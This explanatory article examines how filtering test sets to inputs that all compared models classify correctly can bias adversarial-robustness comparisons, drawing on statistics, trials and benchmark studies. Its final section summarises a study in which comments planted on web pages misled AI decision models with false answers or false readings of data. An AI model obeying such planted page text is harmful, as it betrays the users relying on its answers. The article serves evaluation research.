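People can tell roughly which images every model classifies correctly. When Meding and colleagues showed volunteers one image that the networks always classified correctly and one they always misclassified, the volunteers picked out the easier one 81.4% of the time. In a second experiment, eight people described 300 images. Average model accuracy was 64% on images with a clear main object category and 37% on images without one. It was 61% when the objects looked normal and 34% when they were presented very oddly. So a common-correct set probably contains a larger share of normal-looking images with one clear main object than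 the test set it came from.

### The weak model keeps its borderline images

The filter treats all the models alike in one sense, since each must be right on every surviving image. But it removes very different shares of their own-correct sets. In the invented example with 1,000 inputs, B loses almost nothing:

| | Own-correct set | Share of it that is common-correct | Retention, own-correct set | Retention, common-correct set |
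|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 | 63.3% | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Model B | 600 | 95.0% | 70.0% | 71.1% |

A's retention rises by 20 points and B's by about one. Su and colleagues' filter also affected the models unequally. Based on the published accuracies, the 327 images it kept make up 79% of the images that the small MobileNet classified correctly, but only 40% of those that NASNet, the most accurate model, did.

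The shared set keeps the images that B barely classifies correctly, but it leaves out most of the images that are borderline for A. Models easily misclassify borderline images after small changes. Across 44 classifiers, Wei and colleagues found that the fifth of correctly classified images with the lowest confidence contained 58% of the failures when cameras recaptured the images from a screen under mild conditions. An image that is borderline for B can be easy for A, so the same 570 images may be a harder test for B than for A.

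### Does the filter correct a bias or create one?

It can do either, as two invented cases show.

Models M and N, from an earlier example, respond identically to the attack, but M looked less robust when each model was tested on the inputs it classified correctly, because M's set included 200 more hard inputs. If M correctly classifies every input that N does, the shared set has 600 easy inputs and 100 hard ones. The attack breaks 190 of these 700 inputs for each model, so its success rate is 27.1% against both and the false gap disappears.

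Now suppose that difficulty runs evenly from 0 to 100. A strong model classifies everything up to 90 correctly and a weak one everything up to 60. The attack lowers each model's limit by 20:

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, whole test set | 70% | 40% |
| Attack success rate, own-correct set | 22.2% | 33.3% |
| Attack success rate, common-correct set | 0% | 33.3% |

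The attack lowers both models' accuracy by 20 points. But the strong model appears fully robust on the common-correct set, because the images it newly misclassifies all lie between 70 and 90, and the weak model already misclassified those without the attack.

The strong model's 0% success rate under this attack is correct for the images that both models classify correctly. It is misleading as a figure for all the images that the strong model classifies correctly, where the rate is 22.2%. Similarly, A's 30.0% attack success rate in the 1,000-input example is correct for the 570 shared images but far too low for the 900 that A classifies correctly. The bias comes from measuring on one set of images and making a claim about another.

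An evaluator has to decide whether the claim is about only the images that all the models classify correctly or about all the images each individual model classifies correctly, and can't settle this by collecting more data.

### Patients who would survive under either treatment

Medical statisticians face a similar problem. Rubin, in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, gives the example of a trial that measures a new drug's effect on quality of life, in which some patients die before they can be assessed. Comparing only the survivors in the two arms can make a life-saving drug look harmful, because the drug may save the sickest patients, whose quality of life is poor. *Long-term memory effects of an incremental blood pressure intervention* similarly notes that if less healthy people live longer because of treatment that lowers blood pressure, their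 presence among the survivors can mask a benefit to cognition.

Frangakis and Rubin (2002), in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*, proposed a general framework for such cases. It groups patients by what would happen to them under each treatment. The treatment a patient actually receives can't change that pair of outcomes, so a comparison within a group is a comparison of like with like. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* names the four groups. To apply them here, let model A be the treatment, model B the control, and a correct answer before the attack "survival":

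| Group of patients | Matching inputs | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Always-survivors | Both models right before the attack | 570 |
| Protected: survive only if treated | Only A right | 330 |
| Harmed: survive only if untreated | Only B right | 30 |
| Never-survivors | Neither right | 70 |

The common-correct set corresponds to the always-survivors in a medical trial. Own-correct scoring corresponds to comparing each arm's survivors, and whole-test-set scoring to assigning a quality-of-life score of zero to every patient who dies. *Statistical methods and graphical displays of quality of life with survival outcomes* accepts that last approach where zero is a reasonable value, but notes that few questionnaires define a score for death. Scoring a classifier is easier because a wrong answer counts as a failure.

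Comparing models avoids the hardest part of the medical problem, where each patient receives only one treatment and nobody can know which survivors would also have lived under the other. Medical researchers have to fill that gap with assumptions such as monotonicity, which says that the treatment never causes a death that the control would have prevented, so the harmed group is empty. An evaluator can run both models on every image. If each model gives the same clean answer every time, the evaluator can see which group each image belongs to and check whether monotonicity holds. It fails in the example, because B is right on 30 images that A gets wrong.

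The limits of principal stratification also apply here. A result for always-survivors gives no information about the other groups, even if researchers know exactly who the always-survivors are. Adding a third treatment to a trial would also leave fewer always-survivors, since patients would have to survive under all three. Researchers also dispute whether always-survivors are the right group to study. Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification: A Goal or a Tool?*, examined the framework's conceptual basis and asked its users to clarify its value for estimating the effects they care about. Someone who wants to know how an attack affects two models given the same starting point can treat the common-correct result as the goal. For someone choosing a model to deploy, it is at best a tool for explaining why scores on the whole test set differ.

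### A third model can reverse the order of two others

A and B nearly tie on their 570 shared images. Suppose that half of these show cats and half show dogs, and that A holds up better on cats and B on dogs. A third model, C, then joins the comparison. It is decent at recognising cats and poor at recognising dogs, so only 300 images survive:

| | Cats | Dogs | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared by A and B** | 285 | 285 | |
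| A still right under attack | 228 | 171 | 70.0% |
| B still right under attack | 190 | 215 | 71.1% |
| **Shared by A, B and C** | 240 | 60 | |
| A still right under attack | 192 | 36 | 76.0% |
| B still right under attack | 160 | 45 | 68.3% |

B led by about one point and now trails by almost eight, although both models and their results on each image are unchanged. C's errors removed most of the dog images, so the comparison now covers mainly cats. The other two scoring rules would give the same results as before.

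If one of the compared models always answered "cat", only images of cats would remain. Real models have a less extreme effect, but Meding and colleagues found that some classes were particularly easy or hard for their networks. A filtered set is therefore unlikely to keep the original class balance, even when none of the models is obviously broken.

A weak model can also make a comparison less informative without reversing it. If C classifies only very easy images correctly, only those images remain, and a moderate attack may make A and B misclassify almost none of them. Both models then score near 100% retention, and their ranking depends on a handful of images.

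Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, also found scores bunched together, but at the low end. They studied a method that filters easy examples out of language tests. It trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the examples, drops the examples that enough of those classifiers get right, and repeats. Most of the 18 models they evaluated scored between 80% and 90% on the full version of MNLI, a three-way inference dataset. After filtering with a strong model, none scored above 45%, not far from chance. The ranking of the models was unstable and depended heavily on which model was used for filtering. The study measured ordinary accuracy, with no attack, but it shows how much the choice of filtering model can affect rankings when filtering leaves scores close together.

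### Wrong labels that every model repeats

The common-correct rule probably helps by removing some mislabelled images from the test set. Meding and colleagues cite an estimate that around 6% of ImageNet's validation images have label errors. If a photograph of a wolf is labelled "husky", a model that predicts "wolf" on the clean image is marked wrong, so the image is excluded. The more models are compared, the more likely it is that at least one predicts the true class and the image is removed.

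Phang and colleagues used a filter that kept the examples models found hard, and a disproportionate share of these were ones on which human annotators had disagreed. A filter that keeps the examples every model finds easy should therefore discard many of the examples that annotators disagreed on.

Some mislabeled images will remain, however, and they aren't a random selection. If the training data also label some wolves as huskies, every model may answer "husky" for a wolf labeled "husky", and the image stays. An attack that then changes a model's answer to "wolf" counts as a success, even though the new answer is correct. Adding more models trained on the same data won't help much, so someone has to look at the images.

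### Attacks chosen because they fooled particular models

In the comparisons described so far, the pool of models determines which clean inputs remain, and attack results do not affect the choice. *DecisionRobust*, the October 2026 benchmark for decision models, also selects among the attacks. Its 10,093 candidate texts were altered to fool one model, Jev 1.13, then tested on that model and five others. Selection favoured alterations that fooled more of the six, and an alteration counted as fooling a model only if that model had answered the clean version correctly. After checks on meaning and balancing across tasks, 141 alterations remained. They were evaluated on 30 models, 24 of which had not been used for selection. For images, the benchmark used five selection models and 12 held-out ones.

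Averaging the published accuracies over the models in each group gives a large difference:

| Test and group | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy under attack | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered texts, 6 selection models | 88.4% | 47.2% | 41.2 |
| Altered texts, 24 held-out models | 78.7% | 59.5% | 19.2 |
| Altered images, 5 selection models | 84.0% | 41.8% | 42.2 |
| Altered images, 12 held-out models | 76.1% | 69.3% | 6.8 |

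The selection procedure would produce a gap like this even if all the models were equally robust. Suppose an attack fools each of two models on 20% of inputs, and an evaluator keeps only the cases in which it fooled the first. The first model's failure rate on those cases is 100%, while the second's is higher than 20% only to the extent that the two share weaknesses. The procedure also inflates the selection models' accuracy before the attack, because an alteration counts as successful only if those models classified the original input correctly.

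The drops could also come from how the attacks were made, since some were built using the selection models. The text attacks were tuned to Jev, but the other five selection models still fell by 35.2 points on average. Some of the image attacks were computed on three of the five selection models, but the other two, OneJev-4B and StandardOne-8B, still fell by 42.5 and 33.5 points.

StandardOne-3B, a smaller relative of StandardOne-8B among the held-out models, fell by only 11.0 points. Yet on all 160 optimised images, before any selection, the attack had succeeded less often on the 8B model (7.0%) than on the 3B model (10.9%). That looks like a selection effect, but it isn't conclusive, because 127 of the 200 selected images have ordinary corruptions such as blur, which the smaller model may handle better.

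The benchmark can still serve its purpose of collecting difficult attacks and testing whether they work on new models. All 24 held-out text models made errors on them. But its scores shouldn't be used to rank a selection model against a held-out one. Comparisons among the held-out models are safer, though a close relative of a selection model may share some of its handicap. Phang and colleagues found that their filter hurt a model much more when it shared a pretrained base with the filtering model. *DecisionRobust* marks which models took part in the selection, and a planned full version would include the attacks from before this step, which would let others measure the bias directly.

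### Ways to reduce the pool's influence

The easiest check is to leave out each model in turn and recompute the comparison for the others. If the results for every image have been saved, this requires no new attacks. In the example with cats and dogs, it would show that A's lead depends on including C in the comparison.

An evaluator can also use a separate set of inputs for each pair of models, keeping those that both classify correctly, as Mahmood and colleagues did for transfer attacks. The errors of a third model, C, then don't affect the comparison of A and B. But the pairwise results may not combine into a ranking. Suppose the three models are tested on 300 images. Only A and B classify the first 100 correctly, and A withstands the attack on them while B doesn't. Only B and C classify the next 100 correctly, and B withstands the attack while C doesn't. Only A and C classify the last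 100 correctly, and C withstands the attack while A doesn't. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Such cycles are probably rare in practice, but pairwise comparison doesn't rule them out.

If the evaluator selects images using a fixed pool of reference models that aren't part of the comparison, the list stays the same whichever models later join. Some compared models will misclassify some of these images even without an attack, so the evaluator has to report those clean errors or count them as failures. The reference models will also have weaknesses, and if they all came from one family, their shared weaknesses would affect which images are selected.

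Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, used this kind of separation on five question-answering benchmarks, without attacks. They split the language models into two halves by owner, used one half to identify which questions favoured particular model families beyond what ability would explain, and scored the other half on the questions that did so least. The overall rankings hardly changed. However, among pairs of models from different families that had started within one percentage point of each other, 30.9% to 47.1% swapped places on four of the benchmarks, compared with typically 11.4% to 25.2% under random selections of the same size and difficulty. On the fifth benchmark the two rates were about equal. Selecting inputs with separate models therefore prevents a compared model from influencing its own test set, but the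 order of closely scored models can still depend on which inputs are selected.

Zheng and Yang also used weights to preserve the original mix of questions. If a group had n questions and k remain, each remaining question counts n/k times. The same method gives each cat in the 300 images that A, B and C share a weight of 285/240, or about 1.2, and each dog a weight of 285/60, or 4.75. A's retention returns to 70.0% and B's comes to 70.8%, close to the original near-tie. But 60 dogs now carry half the total weight, which makes the result less precise. Weights also can't restore a class that has disappeared, or correct the bias if adding C removed the hardest dogs and left the easy ones.

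It helps to report results by difficulty as well as by class. An image's difficulty can be defined by whether all, most or few of the reference models classify it correctly. Within each level, the evaluator reports both models' attack success rates on the images that both classify correctly, along with the number of those images. The hardest level may have very few because the weaker model classifies so little correctly there. In that case, the evaluator should also report the stronger model's result on the images that only it classified correctly.

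## How much the result depends on which images are drawn

Evaluators usually attack only a sample of the images that every model classifies correctly. Ozbulak and colleagues surveyed ImageNet studies and found that the most common number of images was 1,000. Two teams that each draw 1,000 images from the same set will get somewhat different success rates, so a gap of a few points between two models may be due to which images were drawn.

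### Ten thousand draws

Ozbulak and colleagues measured this effect in 2021 using seven models: AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and two vision transformers, ViT-B and the larger ViT-L. They used each model in turn to create adversarial versions of all 19,025 images that the seven models classified correctly, then tested these on the other six models.

They used PGD, the momentum attack and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), which searches for a small change that raises a wrong label's score above the others by a set margin. The perturbation limit was large, at 38 on the 0–255 scale. Each attack aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label and switched to another if it failed, up to five times. They counted any wrong answer from the target model as a transfer.

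Each image could transfer in 42 ways, from seven sources to six targets each. The published totals imply that the momentum attack succeeded in 67% of all possible cases, PGD in 22% and CW in 14%. Transfer rates also varied widely between images. Averaged over the three attacks, 585 images transferred fewer than five times out of 42, and 1,743 transferred more than 25 times.

Ozbulak and colleagues then drew 1,000 images at random, calculated the transfer success for individual pairs of models, and repeated this 10,000 times. Transfer success differed by up to 12.5 points between the lowest and highest draws. They concluded that even random sampling can produce conflicting results.

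### Most of the range is ordinary sampling error

A range of 12.5 points sounds alarming for a sample of 1,000, but it describes the two most extreme results out of 10,000. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of testing language models, gives the standard error of a success rate p over n inputs as

**√(p(1 − p)/n).**

At a success rate of 67% and 1,000 images, the standard error is about 1.5 points. The highest of 10,000 random draws should lie about 3.85 standard errors above the average and the lowest about as far below, so chance alone should put them about 11 points apart.

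The supplement to the study gives the extremes for seven pairs of models. These are three of the results for PGD, with the expected range adjusted for drawing from a finite set of 19,025:

| Source and target | Average success | Lowest and highest draw | Range | Expected range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B to ViT-L | 44.7% | 38.7% and 51.2% | 12.5 points | 11.8 points |
| ViT-L to ViT-B | 67.2% | 61.7% and 74.0% | 12.3 | 11.1 |
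| AlexNet to SqueezeNet | 47.8% | 41.2% and 54.8% | 13.6 | 11.8 |

The headline figure matches the first row. The third row has a wider range, but sampling error accounts for most of the range in all three rows.

One entry elsewhere in the supplement has a wider range than random sampling should produce. CW attacks computed on ViT-L and tried on AlexNet succeed 12.5% of the time on average, so the lowest and highest rates should be about 8 points apart. The table lists 6.1% and 18.2%, which are about 12 points apart. The lowest draw would be more than six standard errors below the average, which is practically impossible in 10,000 random draws. The entry probably contains an error, or the sampling differed from the description.

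The range also grows with the number of draws. For ViT-L to ViT-B, 100 draws would typically span about 7 points and a million about 14, with the same images and models. A team that runs one evaluation draws only once. The difference between two independent draws has a standard deviation of about 2 points and exceeds 4 points only about one time in 20.

Some images transfer almost everywhere and others almost nowhere, but this variation doesn't widen the range for a single source and target. Each image either transfers or fails to, so the standard error depends only on the overall share that transfers.

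### Choosing images by confidence

Selecting images on purpose can change the result far more than random sampling does. Ozbulak and colleagues looked for a cheap way to tell in advance which images are easy to attack, and settled on the ratio

**Q = second-largest class probability / largest class probability.**

If a model gives "husky" a probability of 80% and "wolf" 8%, Q is 0.1 and the model is confident. If it gives them 45% and 40%, Q is about 0.89 and a small change may swap the two. For PGD, Q correlated at 0.58 with the number of transfers and at −0.64 with the size of the change needed (in Euclidean distance).

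They sorted the 19,025 images by Q and repeated the draws within the most confident tenth and the least confident tenth. The average success rates for PGD were:

| Source and target | All images | Most confident tenth | Least confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L to ViT-B | 67.2% | 52.6% | 86.0% |
| ViT-B to ViT-L | 44.7% | 27.5% | 72.8% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 29.4% | 7.4% | 69.2% |
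| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 27.7% | 5.4% | 73.2% |
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 | 33.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| ViT-L to AlexNet | 34.2% | 1.7% | 88.2% |
| AlexNet to SqueezeNet | 47.8% | 5.6% | 94.0% |

The gap between the two tenths ranges from 33.4 points in the first row to 88.4 points in the last. Even in the first row, selecting images by confidence affects the result more than chance does. The lowest draw from the least confident tenth was 83.2%, while the highest of the 10,000 draws from all images was 74.0%.

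All seven models classified every image in the table correctly, so the common-correct rule doesn't prevent this kind of selection. A team could select images this way by accident, for example by keeping only those that a model classifies with at least 90% confidence so that the examples look clean. A larger sample would reduce random error but not the bias.

Selecting images by confidence might also change which model looks more robust. On the most confident tenth of images, the attack on AlexNet succeeded 1.7% of the time and the attack on ResNet-50 succeeded 7.4% of the time. On the least confident tenth, the rates were 88.2% for AlexNet and 69.2% for ResNet-50. The attacks came from different sources, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two models. But it does show that success rates can rise at very different speeds as confidence falls, so the ranking of two models on one narrow band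 of confidence could easily reverse on another.

### What trimming achieved

Ozbulak and colleagues suggested removing the images at both ends of the Q ranking, and reported that this cut the range from 12.5 to 7.6 points. These figures match the PGD results for ViT-B to ViT-L after removing the most confident and least confident quarters of the images, which left 9,511.

That reduction is hard to explain. The average success rate on the trimmed set was 42.0%, close to the original 44.7%, so the success rates across 10,000 random draws of 1,000 images should still span about 11 points. A range of 7.6 points would be typical of roughly 100 draws. In the opposite direction, from ViT-L to ViT-B, the same trimming reduced the range only from 12.3 points to 10.1, much closer to the range expected from random sampling.

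Trimming also changes the quantity being measured. It lowered the average by 2.7 points for ViT-B to ViT-L and by 4.1 points for ViT-L to AlexNet. Both drops are larger than the standard error of a single draw. Trimming therefore introduces a lasting bias, and it may not reduce the noise.

A better use of Q is to draw images from each confidence band in proportion to its size, so that no sample contains too many easy or hard images. With three bands (the two outer quarters and the middle half), the published averages imply that this reduces the standard error modestly, by about 15% for ViT-L to AlexNet but only about 2% for ViT-L to ViT-B. Stratifying keeps every image eligible and does not change the average.

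### Images that resist attack

Selecting images by attack result has an even stronger effect. For *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Pestana, Liu and colleagues deliberately collected images that are hard to attack. They downloaded about a million photographs from Flickr, kept the 434,337 that DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and Inception v3 all classified correctly, and attacked these with PGD at a budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 2.5/255). Only 15,554 of them (3.6%) were still classified correctly by all three models.

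VGG-16, MobileNet, ShuffleNet and MnasNet were not used to select the resistant images. Under the same attack, these four models classified 41.3% to 57.9% of the resistant images correctly, and none of the images in a comparison set, so resistance to attack carries over to some extent from one model to another. High scores from the models used in the selection would be much weaker evidence of this.

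Weak defences also looked much better on these images. With ResUpNet, a defence that tries to clean the image before classification, MobileNet classified 73.5% of the attacked resistant images correctly, against 15.6% of the comparison images. Pestana and colleagues call such images "defense-friendly". They say some papers have hand-picked clean images and reported defence accuracies near 100%. They agree, though, that an evaluation should leave out images the model already gets wrong.

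The resistant images cover only 604 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and half of those classes have seven resistant images or fewer. A classifier using only greyscale texture statistics could tell resistant images from others 75% of the time, and images whose neighbouring pixels had similar brightness were more likely to be resistant.

Pestana and colleagues doubt that the gap between a model's two highest raw scores reliably indicates an image's robustness, because many of the non-resistant images in their test had larger gaps than the resistant ones. Their finding is compatible with the results for Q, even though Q = e^(−gap) for a standard classifier, so sorting images by Q gives the same order as sorting by the gap, in reverse. Q's correlation of 0.58 with transfer counts leaves about two-thirds of the variation in those counts unexplained. Selecting images by Q can therefore change the average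 of a large group substantially, even though Q can be a poor guide to individual images.

Changing the attack may not correct for an unrepresentative sample of images. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, used 100 ImageNet images that 48 models all classified correctly. For each combination of image, source model and target model, they measured how much the image had to change in the attack's chosen direction to fool the target. If one transfer attack needed a large change, the others usually did too.

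However, the best source varied by image, and the one that did best overall was the best choice for only about 60% of the images. An image can therefore be hard to attack from one source and easier from another, so its difficulty depends partly on the models used.

### Comparing two models on one sample

When both models are tested on the same images, an unusually easy sample tends to raise both success rates. Much of this chance variation cancels in the difference between the rates, but only if the analysis uses the paired results. Miller recommends pairing for this reason and calls the gain in precision "free".

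Suppose an attack on 1,000 common-correct images gives these results:

| | B stays right | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays right** | 615 | 85 |
| **A fails** | 115 | 185 |

The attack success rate is 30% against A and 27% against B. If the two rates came from separate samples, the 3-point difference would have a standard error of 2.0 points, so chance could easily explain it.

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, uses only the 200 images on which exactly one model fails. It gives the probability that chance alone would split them at least this unevenly. With b images on which only A fails and c on which only B fails, *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025), which uses the test to compare text classifiers, gives the statistic as

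**χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).**

McNemar's statistic, with the continuity correction, is (115 − 85 − 1)²/200, or 4.2. This is above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, so B's lead is significant, with a p-value of about 0.04. The paired standard error is 1.4 points, compared with 2.0 unpaired.

Calculating the probability of the split exactly is safer when b + c is small. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, does this to compare prompts given to the same model. It calls an unpaired test on shared documents both invalid and less powerful.

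The test treats results as independent, so it overstates the evidence when several come from the same image. Similarly, several attack points in *JevBreak* came from the same record. Miller recommends standard errors that group related results. On one reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, grouping by passage tripled the standard error. For the same reason, the 2,304 source-target combinations that Maho and colleagues examined don't make up for having only 100 images.

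### How many images a 3-point difference needs

A significant result from 1,000 images doesn't mean that 1,000 was enough. If the true difference were 3 points and the models disagreed on 20% of images, as in the example, a study of that size would find a significant difference only about 56% of the time.

Researchers usually plan for 80%. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, gives a formula for the smallest difference a paired test will detect that often at the 5% level. Solved for the number of inputs, it becomes

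**n = 7.85 × d / δ²,**

where d is the share of inputs on which exactly one model fails and δ is the true difference.

| Share on which only one model fails | Images for a 3-point difference | Images for a 1-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 440 | about 3,900 |
| 10% | about 870 | about 7,900 |
| 20% | about 1,740 | about 15,700 |
| 30% | about 2,620 | about 23,600 |

The two versions of the JEV decision model in *JevBreak* disagreed on 16.7% of their shared attack points. At that rate, reliably detecting a 3-point difference would take about 1,460 inputs. If two models disagree on 20% of images, 100 images, the number Maho and colleagues used, are enough to reliably detect only differences of 12.5 points or more.

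If each model were tested on a separate sample of images, detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 27% would take about 3,550 images per model, twice as many as when both models are tested on the same images. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found a similar saving in 40 comparisons of language models, where the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

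Kotawala also proposes reporting the number of inputs used divided by the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size. The ratio for the worked example is 1,000/1,740, or 0.57. In a real case, two language models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. One version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact version gave 0.054, while the ratio was about one half. A ratio below 1 means that a test of this size would often miss a difference this small, not that the models are equal.

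Comparing many models requires even more images, because some pairs will show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten models on the same 1,445 prompts, which gives 45 pairs. Dividing the 5% threshold by 45 is a simple, cautious correction. It roughly doubles the number of images needed, to about 3,700 for detecting a 3-point difference between two models that disagree on 20% of images.

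All these numbers refer to images that remain after filtering. If 38% of the test set passes the filter, as it did for Ozbulak and colleagues, an evaluator who wants 1,740 images that every model classifies correctly has to start with about 4,600.

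## When a correct clean answer may be luck

An image classifier normally gives the same answer for the same picture, so one clean run shows which pictures it gets right. Language models usually pick each word at random from the likely ones, so a model may answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. If an evaluator filters on a single clean run, some of the questions that pass are ones the model got right by luck. When the model later misses them under attack, the evaluator attributes the misses to the attack, even though the model might have missed those questions without it.

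### A rerun with no attack

Suppose a model always answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly and has a 60% chance of getting each of the other 500 right. On average, it gets 800 right in the first run, and the filter keeps those. If the evaluator asks the 800 questions again, the model misses 120 of them. An attack that did nothing would therefore have a success rate of 15%.

Requiring more than one correct clean run helps, but slowly:

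| Correct clean runs required | Questions kept | Kept questions the model can still miss | Missed on one more clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 300 | 120 (15.0%) |
| 2 | 680 | 180 | 72 (10.6%) |
| 3 | 608 | 108 | 43 (7.1%) |
| 5 | 539 | 39 | 16 (2.9%) |

The extra runs remove more of the uncertain questions, which also makes the set easier, but they don't make the model any steadier on those questions.

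Statisticians call this regression to the mean: things selected for one good result tend to do worse the next time. On the rerun, the model also gets 120 of the 200 questions it first got wrong right, so its accuracy on all 1,000 is still 80%. The filter removes those 200 questions, so the filtered set shows the model's losses but not its corrections. Robust accuracy, which requires a right answer both before and under attack, also leaves out corrections, and would be 68% here even without an attack. There is good reason to ignore corrections when a model's answers are fixed, but when they are random, corrections offset the losses that occur by chance.

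The common-correct rule doesn't remove the error. Suppose a model would get 15% of the questions wrong on a second run even without an attack, and the attack breaks 20% of the answers that would otherwise have been right. The model's measured attack success rate is then 15% plus 20% of the remaining 85%, or 32%. A second model that is just as vulnerable but always gives the same answers would score 20% on the same questions. Both models were right on every question in the first run, but the 12-point gap between them doesn't reflect a difference in vulnerability.

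A no-attack control fixes this if the evaluator runs it after the filter, since the run used for filtering has no errors by construction. If 32% of answers are wrong under attack and 15% are wrong in the control, the attack's own effect is (32 − 15)/(100 − 15), or 20%, provided the attack is equally effective on lucky and reliable answers.

### Lucky guesses on four-option questions

Suppose the model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 four-option questions and guesses at random on the other 400. It gets about 700 right, 100 of them by luck. If it makes a new random guess on each run, it misses about 75 of those 700 on a clean rerun, or 10.7%. Keeping only the questions it gets right in three clean runs leaves about six lucky ones, and it then misses less than 1% on another clean run.

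But a model may guess the same way every time. If it picks the first option whenever it can't solve a question, it will repeat its 100 lucky answers in every clean run. To catch these, the evaluator has to shuffle the options between runs, so that the right answer comes first only a quarter of the time.

### Reordered options against plain repetition

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*. Jev, the model family attacked in *JevBreak*, comes from the company TypeSafe. It takes a list of possible answers and returns a probability for each. TypeSafe trains Jev so that these probabilities match how often the answers are right, but has not published the full design. Other developers have built similar models, which Song and colleagues call Jev reproductions.

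Each model answered every question eight times with the options in their original order. A second set of eight consists of the first of those answers, one answer with the order reversed, and six with the options in random orders. The labels moved with the options, and picking the same answer in a new position didn't count as a change. For each set, the loss is the share of initially correct answers that were wrong at least once in the seven later requests.

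| Questions | Model | Lost under repetition | Lost under reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, 300 | Jev 1.13 | 1.1% | 8.7% |
| | Jev 1.14 | 2.7% | 10.2% |
| GPQA Diamond, 198 | Jev 1.13 | 4.1% | 16.4% |
| | Jev 1.14 | 7.1% | 22.1% |
| Main set, 1,700 | Jev 1.13 | 9.2% | 27.0% |
| | Jev 1.14 | 8.8% | 27.8% |
| | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| | GLM-5.3-Flash | 42.1% | 48.0% |

MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, GPQA Diamond contains four-option, graduate-level science questions, and the main set combines graduate-level questions with law exams. The MMLU-Pro counts are small. Jev 1.13 lost 23 of its 265 correct answers under reordering and about three under repetition, while Jev 1.14 lost 27 of its 264 under reordering and about seven under repetition.

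In the last four rows, reordering the options adds fewer losses for GLM-5.3-Flash than for Jev once the repetition arm is taken into account. GLM-5.3-Flash loses the most correct answers under reordering and Jev the fewest, but GLM-5.3-Flash already loses 42.1% when nothing changes, and reordering adds only 5.9 points. For the two Jev versions, it adds 17.8 and 19.0 points. GLM-5.3-Flash also has fewer answers left to lose, but that doesn't explain the difference. If every answer lost under repetition would also be lost under reordering, then reordering breaks about 10% of GLM-5.3-Flash's remaining answers and about 20% of Jev's.

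The control needs the same number of requests as the test, because more requests mean more chances to fail. In the example with 1,000 questions, 15% of the filtered answers fail on a single clean rerun, but 36% fail at least once in seven reruns.

Reordering the answer options isn't an attack, since nobody chose the orders to cause mistakes, and it did little visible harm to accuracy on the whole question set. When Song and colleagues reversed the options, Jev 1.14 lost 113 correct answers and gained 120, so its accuracy rose slightly. An evaluator looking only at the 860 questions it initially answered correctly would report a 13% attack success rate.

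The twelve reproductions show that a correct answer can survive repetition and still be lost under reordering. On the main set, they lost at most 1.3% of their correct answers under repetition, but 23.2% to 64.2% under reordering. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, all twelve gave the same answers every time, so repeating clean runs in the original order would not have removed any of their lucky answers.

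Song and colleagues also applied the common-correct rule, using the 487 main-set questions that both Jev versions and six language models first answered correctly. On each model's own correct answers, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next lost 8 or 9 points more than Jev. That gap disappeared on the shared questions, where Qwen3.8-Flash-Next lost 15.2% and the two Jev versions lost 15.0% and 15.6%. GPT-6.1-sol remained well ahead, with a loss of 1.6%. The gap probably closed partly because the shared set excludes most hard questions that one model got right by luck, since the other seven seldom all answered them correctly. Song and colleagues note that the shared set doesn't equalise how much the models' answers vary when questions are repeated. They give no repetition results for this set, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 15% loss is ordinary variation.

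### Poisoned pages and four sets of correct answers

In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) did test an attack on four decision models: the two Jev versions, OpenAI's Luna Decisions and Microsoft Decision-1. They gave the models 1,440 simple browser tasks, such as clicking the button that shows the sum of two numbers. The attacker could change only a comment on the page, and used it to state either a false answer or a false reading of the data.

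The headline attack success rates cover all 1,440 tasks and count only the wrong answer that the attacker wanted. A separate analysis uses the tasks that each model got right on the clean page, and counts every wrong answer:

| Model | Correct clean tasks | Wrong after a false answer | Wrong after a false reading | Most that one clean rerun should lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 1,365 | 61.4% | 63.5% | 5.2% |
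| Jev 1.14 | 1,389 | 17.6% | 73.1% | 3.5% |
| Luna Decisions | 1,137 | 60.0% | 47.4% | 21.0% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 1,348 | 54.5% | 58.8% | 6.4% |

The middle columns are own-correct rates, and Li and colleagues report neither a common-correct set nor a clean rerun. The last column is a ceiling that follows from clean accuracy. If p is the chance of a right answer on a given task and the runs are independent, the expected share of correct answers lost on one rerun is

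**1 − mean(p²)/mean(p).**

This share can't exceed 1 − mean(p), the clean error rate, because the mean of the squares is never smaller than the square of the mean. In the example with 1,000 questions, the clean error rate was 20% and the loss was 15%.

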